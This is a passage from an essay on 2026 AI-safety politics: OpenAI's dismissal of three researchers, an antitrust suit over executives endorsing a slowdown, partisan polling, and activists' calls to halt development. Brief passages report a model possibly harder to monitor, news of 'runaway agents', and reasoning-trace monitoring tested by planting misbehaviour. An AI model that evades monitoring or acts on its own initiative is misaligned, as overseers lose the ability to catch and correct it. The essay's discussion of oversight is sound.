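- Wang said the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
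- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

All three denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor.

The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the breach investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing the policies as it went along. Dated copies of the policies would largely settle this, and IT records could confirm or refute Wang's story. The researchers have an obvious interest in clearing their names, but they made claims that OpenAI could disprove, while nobody outside the company can check its claims. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say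 little about former staff, and even a careful researcher can mishandle a secret. The public evidence makes the researchers' account more credible, but it does not establish that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety.

Secrecy gave officials similar power over the atomic scientists, but Oppenheimer at least got a transcribed hearing, which a private employer doesn't have to provide. Since January 2026, California has protected AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible managers, but it is not obvious that this covers a conversation with a private evaluator.

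The dismissals could silence others even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that the labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026) goes further in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and concludes that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a stake in the argument, but the difficulty of checking OpenAI's account supports that conclusion.

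### The antitrust suit

Supporters of a slowdown also face a legal risk that the earlier movements did not. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement on September 12, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. They argue that a slower pace would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

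The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. So he shares the researchers' fear but disagrees with them about who should act on it.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also uses the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. This part of the case looks weak because the employees asked for government action, and American courts generally protect joint requests to the government, even from competitors. The claim against the executives is more serious, but publicly agreeing that an idea is good is different from agreeing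 to carry it out. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that same month.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The employees are not defendants, and the suit may fail, but a company lawyer now has a reason to advise staff against signing the next joint statement. Scientists who boycotted missile defense research in the 1980s competed for grants rather than customers and faced nothing similar.

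### Opinion by party

Americans are worried about AI in both parties, though not equally. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports these results:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast, all adults | 64% |
| Too fast, Democrats | 76% |
| Too fast, Republicans | 54% |
| Too slowly, all adults | 8% |
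| Trust Democrats more to handle AI | 23% |
| Trust Republicans more | 21% |
| Trust neither party | 39% |

The 22-point gap between the parties on speed is as wide as the gap Pew found in 2024 on confidence in scientists. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the Republican majority may not be real. The parties are close on other questions. About eight in ten adults, with little difference by party, thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. The parties disagreed more about the reasons for going fast or slow. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats about environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

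A poll published on September 18 found that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but that the public wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). The poll followed weeks of news about runaway agents and warnings from executives, so concern may have eased since.

Politicians have begun to divide more than voters have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two months earlier Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, with cosponsors from both parties. But the twenty members of Congress who wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers in October 2026 were all House Democrats (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Trump opposes a slowdown, and Republican voters could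 follow him, though 54% of them had not done so by late September. Democrats will run the committees of the new Congress, so they will invite most of the researchers who testify in 2027, whatever the researchers' own politics.

Campaign money has so far gone to both parties. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It planned to support friendly candidates of either party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, set up a rival network called Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its groups in February 2026. Funding both parties is safer for researchers than supporting only Democrats, as 314 Action does. But Anthropic's gift revives the suspicion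 about motives, because voters may reasonably ask whether an advertisement about AI safety also promotes the company.

Coalition partners could increase or reduce Republican support. The mix of groups behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives Republican politicians some protection from criticism if they support regulation. If environmental groups' objections to data centers become the movement's main theme, Republicans will probably lose interest, based on the AP-NORC figures.

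### Slowing down and stopping

Researchers inside the companies have mostly asked for less than activists want. The three whom OpenAI dismissed recommended letting outside auditors work inside the company, keeping models possible to monitor, and letting safety staff talk to outside experts. In late September OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic cofounder and other researchers urged policymakers in a paper to look into how companies were building self-improving models. Pause AI, by contrast, wants an international halt to the most advanced development. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to demand that the companies stop.

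Politicians can blur this difference. The House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, which the researchers would welcome. The Democrats also asked him to keep OpenAI's pause on a new model until independent oversight existed, which the researchers' letter had not requested. One of the Democrats, Greg Casar, was a sponsor of the bill to prohibit superintelligence.

Experts are among those making the stronger demands. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call for a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have studied AI risk for many years, argued for a worldwide halt in a 2025 book. People further from the AI companies seem to demand more. Company staff may be moderate because they understand how hard it is for one company to stop while its rivals continue, or because they would have to resign if they asked for more.

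Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, leans toward the less flattering explanation. He told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they overstated how much the race was a coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing," he said, "you should just slow down." His criticism has some force, since OpenAI held back its most powerful model that September without waiting for anyone. But delaying one release is a much smaller sacrifice than going a year without new models, and a company that did that alone could lose the customers who pay for its safety research.

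The dismissed researchers came closest to a middle position. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues wrote that as long as safety depends on this kind of monitoring, companies should not pursue developments that weaken it further. Engineers could roughly test whether a company had met that condition by planting misbehavior and counting how often the monitors caught it. There is no comparable test for the condition in the 2025 call for a ban, which was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe.
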